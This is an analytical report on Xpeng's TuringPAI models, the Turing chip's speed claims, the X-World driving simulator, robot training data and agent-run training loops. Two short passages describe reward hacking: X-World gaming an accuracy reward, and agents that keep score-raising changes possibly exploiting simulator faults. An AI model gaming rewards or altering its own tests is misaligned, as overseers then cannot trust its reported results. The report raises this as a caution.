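*GroundingPI* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several models on RoboCasa-GR1, where a simulated humanoid uses its hands and sees only through a camera in its head. The best model succeeded 39% of the time. These models differed from TuringPAI and were trained differently, so the figure doesn't predict how well TuringPAI would do. But it suggests that a buyer can infer little from a 97% score on LIBERO about how often Iron would hand over the right brochure.

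### Whether driving data helps a robot

Xpeng has far more driving data than robot data, so its plan would be much stronger if driving data could make up for a shortage of robot data. It might well do so in part, because a model that has learned from road video how far away things are, how they look from different sides and what happens when one passes behind another could use that knowledge to guide a robot in a shop. But the model wouldn't learn from driving data how hard to grip a paper cup or how a sticking drawer feels.

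The team trained TuringPAI's driving version on the 298,000 hours of driving after splitting it from the robot version, so the robot version never learned from that data. Driving could have helped the robot version only through the road scenes in the shared model's training material, which were one part of a large mixture.

Even that smaller effect is unknown. To measure it, the team would have to train the shared model twice, once with the road scenes and once with the same amount of other material instead, then give both versions the same robot training and compare them. *TuringPAI* does not include this comparison in its main text or its appendices, which contain examples of the training questions, a fuller breakdown of the driving scores and maps of which parts of an image affected the car's path.

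The test would also need harder tasks than LIBERO's. A model that already succeeds 96.8% of the time can gain at most 3.2 percentage points, and with 2,000 trials per version, a real gain of one point would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Researchers elsewhere have made this comparison for other kinds of data. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) compared a robot model trained without extra data with versions that each had one added type, in simulation and on real robots. Adding ordinary images with text made the robot noticeably better at coping with unfamiliar conditions. TuringPAI's shared model also learned from a great deal of ordinary images and text, which may be another explanation for its LIBERO score. The robot version might have scored just as well without any driving data.

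TuringPAI's own scores on spatial questions are inconclusive. The shared model estimated distances much more accurately than two somewhat larger public models, with an average error of 15% against 38% for the better of the two, which is unsurprising because Xpeng had trained it on such questions. But on RoboSpatial, which tests the spatial understanding robots need, it scored 30 while the others scored 38 and 40. Training a model to estimate distances may not help it much with deciding where a robot's hand should go.

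Yu and colleagues, a group from Xpeng and several universities, provide better evidence for a common foundation. They trained a model to point at objects and draw boxes around them, then used it as the starting point for both driving and handling objects. In the robot tests, they compared different starting models while keeping the action part, the robot data and the amount of training the same. On RoboTwin, a set of tasks for two simulated arms, they trained in tidy scenes and tested in cluttered ones. Their model succeeded 17.6% of the time, and the next best 14.1%. On the humanoid tasks, it did better with half the demonstrations than any rival with three quarters of them.

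The shared model's gain in driving was much smaller. Its average error in the car's position over three seconds was 29.6 cm, compared with 30.1 cm for a general model of similar size from Alibaba. The shared model also receives the car's recent movements, which already give a good idea of where the car will be three seconds later, so better visual perception can add little.

The most relevant result came from leaving out one type of training at a time. Removing the scenes crowded with many objects hurt both driving and handling objects more than removing the training on pointing for robots or on finding an object from a phrase. A car and a robot therefore seem to benefit from some of the same visual skills. This supports sharing an encoder or a vision-language model, but it doesn't show that road data teaches those skills well, because the crowded scenes were general images that anyone can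 collect.

The same experiments also included two versions of RynnBrain, a model Alibaba built for robots. The newer version was better than the older one at driving but worse in all six robot tests. The two versions also differ in their basic design, so the cause is unclear, but an improvement in driving can evidently come with worse performance on robot tasks. A company that uses one model for both cars and robots therefore has to test every update on both.

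This work began as an intern's research project, and *GroundingPI* states in a note that it is separate from Xpeng's commercial models. It uses a visual encoder from the Chinese company Moonshot rather than TuringViT.

Some of Xpeng's newest driving research would be harder to share. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), also by the foundation model team, has the driving model choose two to six short codes before it plans a path, such as those for slowing down or waiting at a red light. In general driving, this cut the average error along the road from 1.65 to 1.32 metres. *X-Mind* (2026), by another Xpeng team, has the model first predict a simple overhead map of the next moments, with lanes, traffic lights and the speed limit. Iron could use the general idea of settling on an intention or imagining the result before moving, but it could not use the codes or the maps. The published experiments cover only driving.

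Xpeng's robotics researchers have mostly used recordings of people as a source of skills. In their experiments with *XPACE*, the real Iron did tasks that were in the human recordings but not in the robot's own, which operators had made by remote control. *IronMind* (2026) uses up to 10,000 hours of first-person recordings and describes hand movements relative to the camera rather than the robot's torso. This makes a person's recording easier to compare with a robot's, since both show hands in front of a camera at head height. Car recordings show no hands, so for now human video is the better-tested way to make up for Iron's shortage of data.

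## The Turing chip's specifications and the speed tests

A shared model is useful to Xpeng only if it runs fast enough on the chips in its cars and robots. Xpeng says the Turing chip has about three times the computing power of Nvidia's Orin-X, but this compares their theoretical peak performance. The foundation model team ran its detailed speed tests on Nvidia hardware. In the most informative test, better software made a driving model almost five times as fast on the same chip.

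### What Xpeng has published about the chip

The Turing has a 40-core processor and two neural processing units, the circuits that do most of the multiplying in a neural network. Xpeng rates each chip at 750 TOPS, according to globalchinaev's *XPeng's self-developed Turing AI Chip is 3 times greater than NVIDIA's* (2025). KrASIA's earlier *Xpeng’s Turing AI chip nears mass production, takes aim at Nvidia* gave 700 TOPS. Xpeng settled the core design only in 2022, after scrapping earlier versions, according to KrASIA's *Is Xpeng’s G7 the new benchmark for assisted driving*.

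The top version of the G7 has three Turing chips and 216 GB of memory, or 72 GB per chip if they share it equally. The launch figures that globalchinaev reported omit the manufacturing process and the memory bandwidth, which is the amount of data the chip can read from memory each second. The designers wanted a chip that would stay competitive for five years, and KrASIA reported that they had to anticipate eight years of technical change, particularly in memory bandwidth. Bandwidth is also the figure an outsider would most need to estimate how fast the chip can run a large model.

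Xpeng has claimed since November 2024 that the Turing can run models with 30 billion parameters, as *Xpeng details new AI Turing chip for its future cars* (2024) reported. The claim is plausible in terms of memory, since such a model takes up 30 GB with one byte per parameter and 60 GB with two, and either would fit in 72 GB. But the claim doesn't include a speed, and a model that needs two seconds to respond would be too slow to steer a car, even if it could answer a passenger's question.

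### Chips in each machine

The table's figures for the cars come from NVIDIA's *An Elevated Experience*, KrASIA and TechWeb, and those for the robotaxi and Iron come from Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day* (2025). Max and Ultra are trim levels. Xpeng planned to move all its models, including the Max versions, to the Turing starting in the second quarter of 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

| Machine | Chips | Total rating |
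|---|---|---|
| Older cars such as the G9, and the 2025 G7 Max | 2 Orin-X | 508 TOPS |
| Max cars with a Turing chip | 1 Turing | 750 TOPS |
| G7 Ultra | 3 Turing | 2,250 TOPS |
| Robotaxi | 4 Turing | 3,000 TOPS |
| Iron, as shown in November 2025 | 3 Turing | 2,250 TOPS |

These totals all agree with 750 TOPS per Turing chip. Some accounts give Iron 3,000 TOPS, which would take four chips, but that figure does not fit the current robot. XPENG used it in April 2025 for an earlier version, without stating the number of chips.

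The totals also overstate the gap between the driving systems. He Xiaopeng compared the G7 Ultra's three chips to nine Orin-X chips, which is correct by rating (2,250 TOPS against 254 for each Orin-X, or 8.9 times as much). The introduction to KrASIA's article misreported this as nearly nine times a *pair* of Orin-X chips, when the correct figure is 4.4. The G7 Ultra uses only two of its Turing chips for driving, and the third runs the cockpit's AI. For driving alone, it has 1,500 TOPS, about three times the 508 in a car with two Orin-X chips.

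The robotaxi's fourth chip may not make its driving model any faster either. Electrek reported that the vehicle has duplicate hardware as a backup. If two of the four chips are backups for the other two, the driving model runs on 1,500 TOPS, the same as in a G7 Ultra.

### Why TOPS does not settle how fast a model runs

To run a model, a chip must read the parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them, and the slower of the two sets the pace. Take a "dense" model with 30 billion parameters, meaning one that uses all of them for every token, and store each parameter in one byte. Xpeng's driving software aims for 12 paths a second, which leaves 83.3 milliseconds (ms) for each. If the chip reads every parameter once per path, it must read

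30 GB × 12 per second = 360 GB per second.

With two bytes per parameter, it would need 720 GB per second. A chip that could read only 200 GB per second would produce fewer than seven paths a second even with one-byte parameters, and a higher TOPS rating wouldn't help.

The chip's arithmetic speed sets a separate limit. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, so this model needs about 60 billion operations per token. At its full 750 TOPS, a Turing could process about 1,040 tokens in 83.3 ms. At TuringPAI's rate of about 307 tokens per large image, seven images, one from each camera, would produce about 2,150 tokens, which would take one Turing at least 172 ms. Two chips sharing the work perfectly would take 86 ms, still slightly over the 83.3 ms limit.

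A 30-billion-parameter model might therefore fit on a Turing chip and still be too slow to drive with. Xpeng could avoid this by using a smaller model, fewer image tokens or a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time.

TuringLLM uses a mixture-of-experts design, which cuts its arithmetic by about 90%. The design reduces memory reads less when the input is long, because different tokens use different experts and the chip still has to read most of the experts' weights.

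*TuringLLM* limits each expert to 1.25 times the average load. With 16,000 tokens, eight experts per token and 256 experts, the average expert receives 500 tokens, so none may take more than 625. If more tokens arrive, the expert keeps those that the router scored highest. This limit and a more flexible way of choosing experts together made the expert layers 1.53 times as fast on average as a conventional design.

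Writing text is also slow because a language model normally produces one token at a time and has to read its parameters again for each. In the tests for *XCoT-VLA*, each extra token took 3.25 ms on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip for data centres. A written explanation of 80 tokens added 260 ms, three times the whole budget for a path, while six of the short driving codes added about 20 ms. The total time with the codes was 39 to 66 ms, depending on the length of the input. That is within the budget, but it leaves out image preparation and other work, and a chip in a car would probably be slower.

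This helps explain why VLA 2.0 uses internal tokens to go from images to actions, a design reported by Electrek. Many earlier VLA models described the scene in words before choosing an action, and generating those sentences takes time.

### Whether one Turing equals three Orin-X chips

Xpeng made the comparison when it first presented the chip in November 2024, and also equated one Turing with two of Tesla's chips. In April 2025, The Star's *Chinese EV maker Xpeng to use own AI chip* (2025) described the threefold advantage as one in computing power. He Xiaopeng repeated the claim to investors in March 2026, according to Internet Info Agency.

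The threefold figure matches the two chips' ratings, since 750 divided by 254 is 2.95. It is therefore a reasonable claim about peak arithmetic, but none of these reports mentions a test in which both chips ran the same model, and nobody has shown that a Turing runs a driving model three times as fast. Even the ratings may not be strictly comparable, because some chipmakers count the extra speed from skipping zeros and others don't.

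The comparison with the Orin-X also makes the Turing look better because the Orin-X is an older chip. KrASIA put the version of Nvidia's newer Thor in recent Xiaomi and Li Auto cars at about 700 TOPS, only slightly below the rating of one Turing. globalchinaev reported that the G7 Ultra's 2,250 TOPS exceeds the 2,000 of the most powerful Thor, but this compares three Turing chips with a single Nvidia computer.

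He Xiaopeng argues that a powerful chip makes driving safer in ways passengers may not notice. He told reporters that weaker chips may handle 3 to 10 camera frames a second and stronger ones up to 30. At 60 km/h, a car travels 1.7 metres between frames at 10 frames a second and 0.6 metres at 30. This is a good reason to want a fast system, but the speed depends on the model and its software as well as the chip, and an Orin-X can now produce 12 paths a second.

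### The driving model on one Orin-X

The foundation model team ran the vision-language part of VLA 2.0 Lite on one Orin-X in four ways. Three used TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained models, and one used Xpeng's XNRT (XPeng Native Runtime). Such a runtime turns a trained model into instructions for a particular chip. It determines how many bits to use for each number, which steps to combine, and when to move data in and out of memory.

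The table gives the times from *TuringPAI*. The last column compares each version's output with the original model's. A value of 1 means that the two outputs, as lists of numbers, point in exactly the same direction.

| Runtime and number format | Time | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| TensorRT, 32-bit numbers (FP32) | 343.9 ms | 1.000 |
| TensorRT, 32-bit with 8-bit integers (FP32 + INT8) | 257.3 ms | 0.968 |
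| TensorRT, 16-bit numbers (FP16) | 180.5 ms | 0.679 |
| XNRT, another 16-bit format with 8-bit integers (BF16 + INT8) | 69.8 ms | 0.998 |

Only the XNRT version fits within 83.3 ms. It is 4.9 times as fast as the 32-bit version and 3.7 times as fast as the TensorRT version that also uses 8-bit numbers. Both gains are larger than the threefold difference between the ratings of a Turing and an Orin-X, so two chips' ratings are a poor guide to their relative speed if one has much better software. A better chip is still useful, because good software would speed up a Turing too.

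**Quantization** means storing numbers with fewer bits. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, so the software chooses a scale *s* and stores each number *x* as the whole number nearest to *x*/*s*. Each stored number takes a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit number, and the chip can do the arithmetic faster.

The rounding error depends on the largest number the scale has to cover. If all the numbers lie between −1 and 1, a scale of 1/127 keeps each of them accurate to about 0.004. If even one number is 100, the scale has to be 100/127, or about 0.79, and every number between −0.39 and 0.39 becomes zero.

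In the TensorRT version, the team used one scale for a whole table of numbers, so an extreme value in one token could make all the others less precise. XNRT calculates a separate scale for each token while the model runs, so an extreme value affects only its own token. For both versions, the team also simulated the rounding during training so that the model would learn to tolerate it. It also used SmoothQuant, which shrinks extreme values and enlarges the matching parameters to compensate.

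FP16 did badly even though 16 bits can hold more detail than 8. Its similarity of 0.679 means that its output pointed about 47 degrees away from the original, compared with 3 degrees for XNRT. *TuringPAI* does not explain the failure, but a likely cause is overflow, since an FP16 number can't be larger than 65,504. BF16 also has 16 bits, but it uses more of them for the size of the number and fewer for its digits, so it can hold numbers about as large as FP32 can, with only two or three significant digits. BF16 worked despite being less precise than FP16, which suggests that the problem was the size of the numbers.

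Linear attention, which the visual encoder uses in most of its layers, could easily produce numbers that large because it adds up products over all the tokens before dividing the result. With 4,096 tokens, products that average 16 would add up to more than FP16 can hold. But FP16 may instead have failed at one of the sensitive steps that XNRT keeps in 32 bits.

The test doesn't show how much each change contributes to the gain. XNRT differs from the 8-bit TensorRT version in its scales, its format for the numbers that aren't 8-bit, and how it combines steps to reduce memory access. Since FP16 had failed, the team left the rest of the TensorRT version in slow 32-bit numbers, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The comparison covers only TensorRT 8.6, and a newer version might do better.

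He Xiaopeng has said that better compilers, the programs that translate models into instructions for a chip, might eventually let one Turing chip replace three. The Orin-X results make this easier to believe. Xpeng could then put fewer chips in each car, but the number of chips would then be an even worse measure of a car's capability.

### What the 69.8 ms leaves out

The 69.8 ms covers only work on the chip's main graphics processor (GPU). It leaves out preparing the images, moving data, the last stage that produces the path, and any work on the Orin-X's separate deep learning accelerator, which runs the convolutional stage. Xpeng reports 12 paths a second in the car itself, so the complete system evidently runs at that rate even with this extra work.

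At 12 paths a second, a new path comes out every 83 ms, but each one can take longer than that to produce, because the accelerator can start on the next images while the GPU is still working on the current ones. For braking, the total delay from camera to path matters more than the number of paths per second. Suppose the accelerator took 40 ms and everything after it took 75 ms. A new path could come out every 75 ms, but each would be based on images at least 115 ms old, and a car at 60 km/h travels 1.9 metres in that time.

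The tests also don't show how accurate the model is on the chip, because the team measured its path errors and simulated collisions in PyTorch, a standard research program, rather than on an Orin-X. XNRT's output differs from the original by an average of 5.7%. The car would probably drive much the same with a difference that small, but *TuringPAI* doesn't report how it affects the path. A small change could matter when the model is undecided between, say, waiting for a cyclist and passing.

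The cars have two Orin-X chips, and VLA 2.0 Lite needs only one, which leaves some room for other functions or a larger model later.

### The robot version on one Orin-X

The team also timed TuringPAI's robot version and π0.5, the larger model it had matched on LIBERO. Both ran on one Orin-X in its highest power mode.

| Stage | TuringPAI, robot version | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 27.3 ms | 84.1 ms |
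| Language model | 60.8 ms | 220.6 ms |
| Action part | 80.2 ms | 117.5 ms |
| Total | 168.3 ms | 422.2 ms |

Xpeng's TuringPAI took 40% as long as π0.5, mostly because its language model is much smaller. The foundation model team rightly presents these times "for reference only". The vision timing starts after each model has turned its images into tokens, so it leaves out TuringPAI's convolutional stage, where it does much of its visual work. The two models also used different kinds of input. A fair comparison of the complete systems would probably show a smaller lead for TuringPAI, though the times would have to change a great deal to put π0.5 ahead.

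The action part takes almost half of TuringPAI's time because it refines its output in ten steps of about 8 ms each. Using fewer steps would speed it up, but the movements would have to stay accurate. The language models ran in PyTorch's ordinary mode rather than XNRT, so they could probably be made faster too.

At 168.3 ms per calculation, the model could produce nearly six batches a second, each with six movements. That is enough for steady motion if the robot works from a queue of movements, as Iron does, but the robot then acts on slightly old images. If a customer moves a brochure just after the cameras capture it, the hand will keep reaching for the old position until the next batch. The team plans to address this.

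These times don't reveal how fast Iron would be, because it has three Turing chips and a much harder job than the simulated arm.

### Measurements on the Turing itself

Xpeng reported two performance figures for the Turing chip at CVPR 2026, a leading computer vision conference. It said its driving system had a delay of 80 ms in the car and that the chip and the VLA model together used 82.5% of the available computing power (量子位, *CVPR 2026*, 2026). Xianming Liu, the head of Xpeng's General Intelligence Center, gave the talk (XPENG, 2026).

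A delay of 80 ms would be just short enough for 12 paths a second. The 80 ms can't be compared directly with the 69.8 ms on an Orin-X, because VLA 2.0 Lite is a small model and the Orin-X timing covers only part of the work. A proper comparison would require knowing the size of the model on the Turing, the number of chips, and the points where the timing began and ended.

The 82.5% would be very good for a real driving model, and would mean that each chip does about 619 trillion useful operations a second. It is also more believable than the claim, made at the G7's launch and repeated by globalchinaev, that the Turing's custom design allows 100% use, because a chip reaches 100% only if it never waits for data.

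The foundation model team's papers show that Xpeng designs its models to suit the Turing chip, but the papers' main speed tests use other chips. *TuringViT* describes its encoder as efficient on Turing chips but reports the encoder's speed on an RTX 3080 Ti, an Nvidia card for gaming computers. It also states that the method does not depend on Xpeng's hardware.

The team chose simple operations to suit the chip, and *TuringLLM* gives an example. Most language models repeatedly rescale their numbers, which means adding up the squares of a whole list before changing any number in it. TuringLLM instead uses Dynamic Tanh, a function that treats each number separately and is simpler for a chip to run. But the team estimated the model's speed on an H800, Nvidia's data-centre chip for China, by timing one layer of each type and adding up the results. By this estimate, TuringLLM read an input of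 128,000 tokens 2.2 times as fast as the fastest of three Qwen3 models, and an input of 32,000 tokens 1.2 times as fast.

No independent speed test of the Turing appears to be public. Xpeng could easily run a useful comparison, because it offers VLA 2.0 Lite both for cars with one Turing and for cars with Orin-X chips. Running the same version on both, with equally accurate output, would show how much faster the Turing is in practice. Measuring power use too would be especially useful for Iron, since its chips and legs share a battery.

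### Moving VLA 2.0 from Turing to Orin-X

A trained model is a set of numbers and a list of operations, so it isn't permanently tied to one chip. But Xpeng can't simply copy its flagship driving model to an older car, because the model may be too large for the car's memory, run too slowly, or depend on operations that the older chip handles badly. TechWeb similarly described the Turing and the Orin-X as differing in chip design, computing power, memory and response time.

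Xpeng therefore used distillation, with the flagship model as the teacher and a smaller model as the student. The teacher can produce its answers on any large enough computer, and the student can learn from them without running on a Turing chip. While training the student, the engineers also designed a new visual encoder for the Orin-X cars and rewrote low-level software. They paid particular attention to rare, complicated scenes, where a small model is most likely to fall short of a large one.

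The published research does not cover the step in which the flagship driving model is used to train the student model. The driving results in *TuringPAI* therefore don't show how much the student gained from the flagship, or how much of the flagship's ability it kept.

Xpeng first released VLA 2.0 Lite in September 2026, for cars with a single Turing chip. The version for the Orin-X chip has the same name but may not be identical, since it has a new encoder.

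The speed tests confirm that VLA 2.0 Lite doesn't need a Turing chip. They are weaker evidence about the flagship, which may well be too large for an Orin-X. Even then, the flagship might not need a Turing chip, because a powerful newer Nvidia chip such as Thor might run it. Xpeng would have to adapt the software, as it did for the Orin-X, but it has now shown that it can do this well.

XNRT also complicates He Xiaopeng's argument for developing chips and models together. Xpeng got a large gain from fitting its model closely to the hardware, as he would predict, but on a chip it bought from a supplier. Designing the Turing may have helped Xpeng's engineers, and owning the chip lets them change the hardware as well as the software. So far, though, the best-documented gain comes from software alone. Unless tests show that the Turing runs these models better than the chips Xpeng could buy, the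 case for making it depends mainly on cost and supply.

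## Shared training data and simulators

Xpeng's engineers need recordings to train a driving model and a safe place to test it. Their simulator, X-World, provides the test environment and some of the training data. The engineers can use little of this for Iron beyond the tools that sort and score recordings.

### How X-World works

If a driver waited behind a stopped car but a new driving model steers around it, the recording has no images from the other lane. Engineers can rebuild the street in 3D from the recording, but XPENG said in April 2026 that these reconstructions often fail when the car moves far from its original route.

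X-World generates the missing video instead. *X-World* (2026), published in March by the company's generative world model team, lists what the simulator takes in: recent video from seven cameras, the car's next movements (speed, curvature, roll and pitch) and, optionally, the positions of lanes and other road users. It then draws one plausible future from a probability distribution:

*p*(next video | past video, movements, scene conditions).

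The team started from Wan 2.2, a public video model with 5 billion parameters, and trained it on ten-second clips at 12 frames a second. During training, the computer mixes real video *x* with random noise *ε*, in a proportion *σ* between 0 and 1:

mixture = (1 − *σ*)*x* + *σε*.

The model receives the mixture and learns to predict *ε* − *x*, the direction from the video to the noise. To generate new video, it starts with pure noise and moves in the opposite direction, a step at a time.

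After the first stage of training, the model needed about 50 steps per clip and used later frames to work out earlier ones. This made it unsuitable for interactive tests, where later frames depend on what the driving model does next. In the second stage, the team cut the steps to four and restricted the model to past frames. They also trained it on its own generated video, because in a long test each small error affects all the images that follow.

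### One loop of a test

One example in *X-World* starts from a drive in which the car waited behind another that was in fact parked. A test of a new driving model would go like this:

1. The driving model receives images of the parked car ahead and outputs a path that bends to the left.
2. The simulator moves the virtual car a short way along that path and calculates its new speed and direction.
3. X-World generates the next images from all seven cameras. The parked car moves to the right of the front view, and more of the next lane comes into sight.
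4. The driving model receives these images and chooses its next path.

In this example, the driving model went around the parked car. In another, the team inserted a cyclist riding out from behind a black car, and the driving model stopped in time.

Engineers can either fix the routes of other road users or let X-World generate their behaviour. Fixing the routes allows exactly the same test to be repeated on every new driving model, but a cyclist, for example, won't brake or swerve to avoid the car. Two driving models may face different traffic if X-World generates the behaviour.

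Generating the images is slow. *X-World 1.6* (2026), the team's November report, gives times for a machine with four accelerator chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip company, running 12 tests at once. Each test received new images every 8.9 seconds on average, down from 18.7 before the team optimised the software. At 12 frames a second, one second of simulated driving took about 107 seconds. The delay doesn't affect the driving model, because simulated time stops until the next images are ready, but it limits how much Xpeng can test.

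In April, XPENG said it had more than 500,000 simulation scenarios, up from 30,000 a year earlier, and that its daily simulated distance was equivalent to 30 million kilometres of real driving. At 60 km/h, that distance takes 500,000 hours, so about 20,800 virtual cars would have to drive day and night. At the speed in *X-World 1.6*, each car would need 37.5 accelerators, or about 780,000 in total. Most of the distance must therefore come from simulation that needs less computing power, or "equivalent" must mean that a kilometre of difficult traffic counts as many ordinary ones.

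### What the two papers measured

The March results are almost entirely pictures, which don't show how often the simulator fails. In these examples, X-World turns the car left where the real one turned right, keeps other vehicles in specified places for six seconds, and generates 24 seconds of video without obvious breakdown.

*X-World 1.6* has numbers, though most of them only compare the new version with the old one.

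| Measure | X-World 1.6 compared with 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Average distance between the end points of paths chosen from generated and real video | 20.9% shorter |
| Cases in which that distance is under 1 metre | Up 5.6 percentage points |
| Cases in which it is under 2 metres | Up 9.4 percentage points |
| Cases in which it is under 5 metres | Up 10.6 percentage points |
| Reproduction of a known driving failure | Better in 19% of cases, similar in 77.4%, worse in 3.6% |
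| Gap between two cameras' lines of sight to the same object | 16.9 cm, down from 18.4 cm |

The distance between end points is the most useful measure, because it tests whether a driving model behaves the same way in the simulator as it does with real images. But the 20.9% cut is relative, so it could mean a fall from about 5 metres to 4 or from about 1 metre to 0.8, and a 4-metre error is more than the width of a lane. The results for known failures are also relative, so a "similar" case could be one that both versions reproduced well or one that neither did.

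The images themselves improved only a little in version 1.6. It did better than the old version on seven of nine automatic measures of consistency, mostly by small margins. When people marked the faults in 30 pairs of videos, version 1.6 did better in 17 pairs and the old version in 11, with two ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

Progress is clearer in what engineers can control. They can now set traffic lights and road markings, which they need to test whether a car stops at a red light. They can also change the traffic at a real junction while keeping its buildings and road layout fixed, which the team calls Virtual City. X-World's main remaining weakness is memory. It can generate more than 30 seconds of video, but a shopfront hidden behind a lorry for a while may look different when it reappears.

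X-World 1.6 can also turn an ordinary dashcam video from the internet into seven-camera training material. This gives Xpeng access to many more unusual events, but X-World has to generate most of the side and rear views, so a driving model could learn from traffic that did not exist.

### Training a driving model in the simulator

A driving model that learns by copying people has few examples of recovery from danger to learn from, because human drivers seldom come close to crashing. Reinforcement learning lets it practise in X-World. The model tries different actions and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

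*X-World 1.6* cites RoXDrive, a 2026 study by Hongbin Lin, Chaoda Zheng and colleagues, as a public example of the method. RoXDrive keeps the simulator unchanged while the driving model learns, and rewards the model for safety, progress, comfort and staying near the centre of the lane. *X-World 1.6* does not repeat any of RoXDrive's results, and Xpeng does not present the study as a description of how it trains its own product.

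As the driving model learns, it gets into situations that were rare in the recordings. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that a simulator left unchanged fails most often in those situations. One robotics method, World-VLA-Loop, deals with this by feeding the new attempts back into the simulator's training. *HelloWorld* (2026), about another driving simulator, describes how the problem grows during a test. The driving model makes decisions from generated images while the simulator builds on its own earlier output, so both move away from the recorded drive.

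The driving model might also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If cyclists sometimes vanished when the car came close, driving straight at them would earn a good score. Xpeng's team met a related problem, known as reward hacking, when it used reinforcement learning to improve X-World. With a reward only for accurate movement, X-World raised its score without really improving. Adding a reward for picture quality made the training more stable.

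Other companies have shown that the general approach can work. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model that the American company comma.ai trained in a learned simulator and used in a real driver assistance system. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions and more completed scenarios after similar training, but the tests were also simulated, so the gains may not carry over to real roads.

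Xpeng has run its training loop with X-World 1.6 from start to finish. Its road testers noticed improvements in the resulting model's driving, but *X-World 1.6* does not quantify them. Testers can notice hesitation or a rough lane change on an ordinary drive, but they are much less likely to detect a change in the risk of a serious crash, because such crashes are rare.

### Data for the robot

Xpeng has a separate facility for robot data, which collects recordings and checks training in more than 250 scenarios across 15 types of job. TechWeb reported that it reuses the car business's data-processing and evaluation tools. The number of scenarios is a poor measure of variety, which matters because a robot would learn less from a hundred recordings of one brochure rack than from ten recordings of ten different racks.

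Xpeng doesn't name the tools, but its work on X-World suggests which ones could transfer. The car team has software that rejects video that flickers or was shot through a dirty lens, which would work on a robot's cameras with few changes. The team also attaches more than 150 kinds of tag to its recordings so engineers can find rare events. Xpeng could reuse the search system for robots, but it would have to replace tags for merging and U-turns with tags for dropped objects and failed grasps.

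AI-assisted labelling could also save a lot of work. In *X-World 1.6*, five people took two days to mark the faults in 150 generated videos from scratch, but only one day to correct an AI model's marks on the same videos. They may have been faster partly because they already knew the videos. A robot team would also have to train the AI model on its own examples of faults.

Neither these tools nor better video can make up for the lack of information about touch, grip and balance in driving data. A hand holding a glass firmly can look identical to one about to drop it, and only the pressure on the fingers tells them apart. Xpeng therefore trains contact, object handling and whole-body control with real robots. Touch sensors cover more than 80% of Iron's hands, arms, hips, legs and feet, and can record friction and slipping as the robot works.

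Xpeng announced in August 2026 that the foundation model behind VLA 2.0 was also running on Iron, according to *小鹏第二代VLA大模型重大升级* (闫, 2026), a report based on company material. If so, the car and the robot share more than Xpeng's papers suggest.

Robot recordings are much more expensive to collect than driving recordings. About a million Xpeng cars produce driving data as customers use them, but the company has to build each robot and pay people to set up its tasks. This is one reason Xpeng wants to make Iron in quantity before many customers are ready to buy it. Robots in its own shops can record real visitors, although a robot that mostly greets people will produce few examples of difficult grasps.

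### AI agents and "recursive self-improvement"

At the 2026 AI Day, Xpeng said that AI agents had run the training loop for VLA 2.0 on their own since version 6.4.0, and that this made training 10 to 12 times faster overall. It also claimed "recursive self-improvement" and self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

An agent is an AI program that carries out a long task using software tools. In a training loop, it might choose recordings, start a training run, test the new model in a simulator, look for a pattern in the failures and choose better recordings for the next run. Xpeng's announcement doesn't specify which of these steps the agents do or when an engineer has to approve the result.

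The basic claim is believable. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (赵志民, 2026) describes a research system called AIDE² that worked unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improvements. The tenfold gain is harder to judge because Xpeng doesn't say what it measured. It could be the length of one training run, the time from spotting a fault to approving a new model, or the number of experiments completed in a week.

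If agents replace only the human work, a cycle still takes at least as long as its computing. A gain of 10 to 12 times is therefore possible only if computing took no more than 8% to 10% of the old cycle, or about two days of a three-week cycle. TuringLLM's main training alone took 22 days, so Xpeng has probably either made the computing faster as well or is counting something other than the time for a full cycle.

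Xpeng had already made a similar claim in August, 闫 reported, saying that the amount of data its system could process in a training run had risen tenfold in half a year. The two figures may partly describe the same improvement, so multiplying them into a hundredfold gain would be wrong.

"Recursive self-improvement" usually means more than automated training. *递归自我改进* (王零壹, 2026) distinguishes between an AI that improves some other system and one that improves *itself*, then uses the improved version to make the next improvement. Xpeng's agents improve a driving model, which may then brake more smoothly but doesn't make the agents better at designing experiments. Self-distillation comes closer, since the model helps to train its successor, but the successor isn't necessarily a better teacher.

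Xpeng's loop would fit the stricter meaning if the agents also improved their own tools or methods and each round made the next one more productive. There is no evidence of this in the announcement. Chinese AI companies mostly apply the phrase to changes in the systems used to build AI, according to Leiphone's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, and Xpeng uses it in a similar way. As of September 2026, 赵志民 had found no public evidence of a system that had become better at improving itself.

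Automated training can still be very valuable without that. Xpeng used the same methods to speed up its work on VLA 2.0 Lite for Orin-X cars. But faster training makes mistakes in the tests more harmful. If agents keep whichever changes raise a simulator score, they can find the simulator's faults much faster than people would. Xpeng therefore needs tests that the agents can't alter, including drives on real roads.

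## Results from customers' cars

Xpeng reports that in cars with the full version of VLA 2.0, the system drives about half the distance the cars travel, and that drivers took over less often in its first month than in the month before. The company gives few details of how it calculated these figures. They are good evidence that customers use the system a lot, but weak evidence that it prevents crashes. A stockbroker that recommends Xpeng's shares ran the most detailed outside test, before the general release.

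### How many cars have the chip

Xpeng had shipped more than 200,000 Turing chips by 20 March 2026 and was aiming for nearly a million a year, Internet Info Agency reported. The shipment figure appears to be the latest public total.

A Max car has one Turing chip, an Ultra SE has two and an Ultra has three, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The 200,000 chips were therefore enough for between 67,000 and 200,000 cars, or fewer if some of the chips went to Volkswagen.

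The target of a million chips looks hard to reach because Xpeng has sold fewer cars than it planned. With the sales goal in KrASIA's *Xpeng targets 600,000 deliveries in 2026*, it would have needed fewer than two chips per car. Based on the figures in 黄 (2026), *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布*, Xpeng will deliver about 395,000 cars between April and December. Even if all the chips shipped by March counted towards 2026, those cars would need an average of two chips each to reach the target. Many have only one, and the cheapest trims have none.

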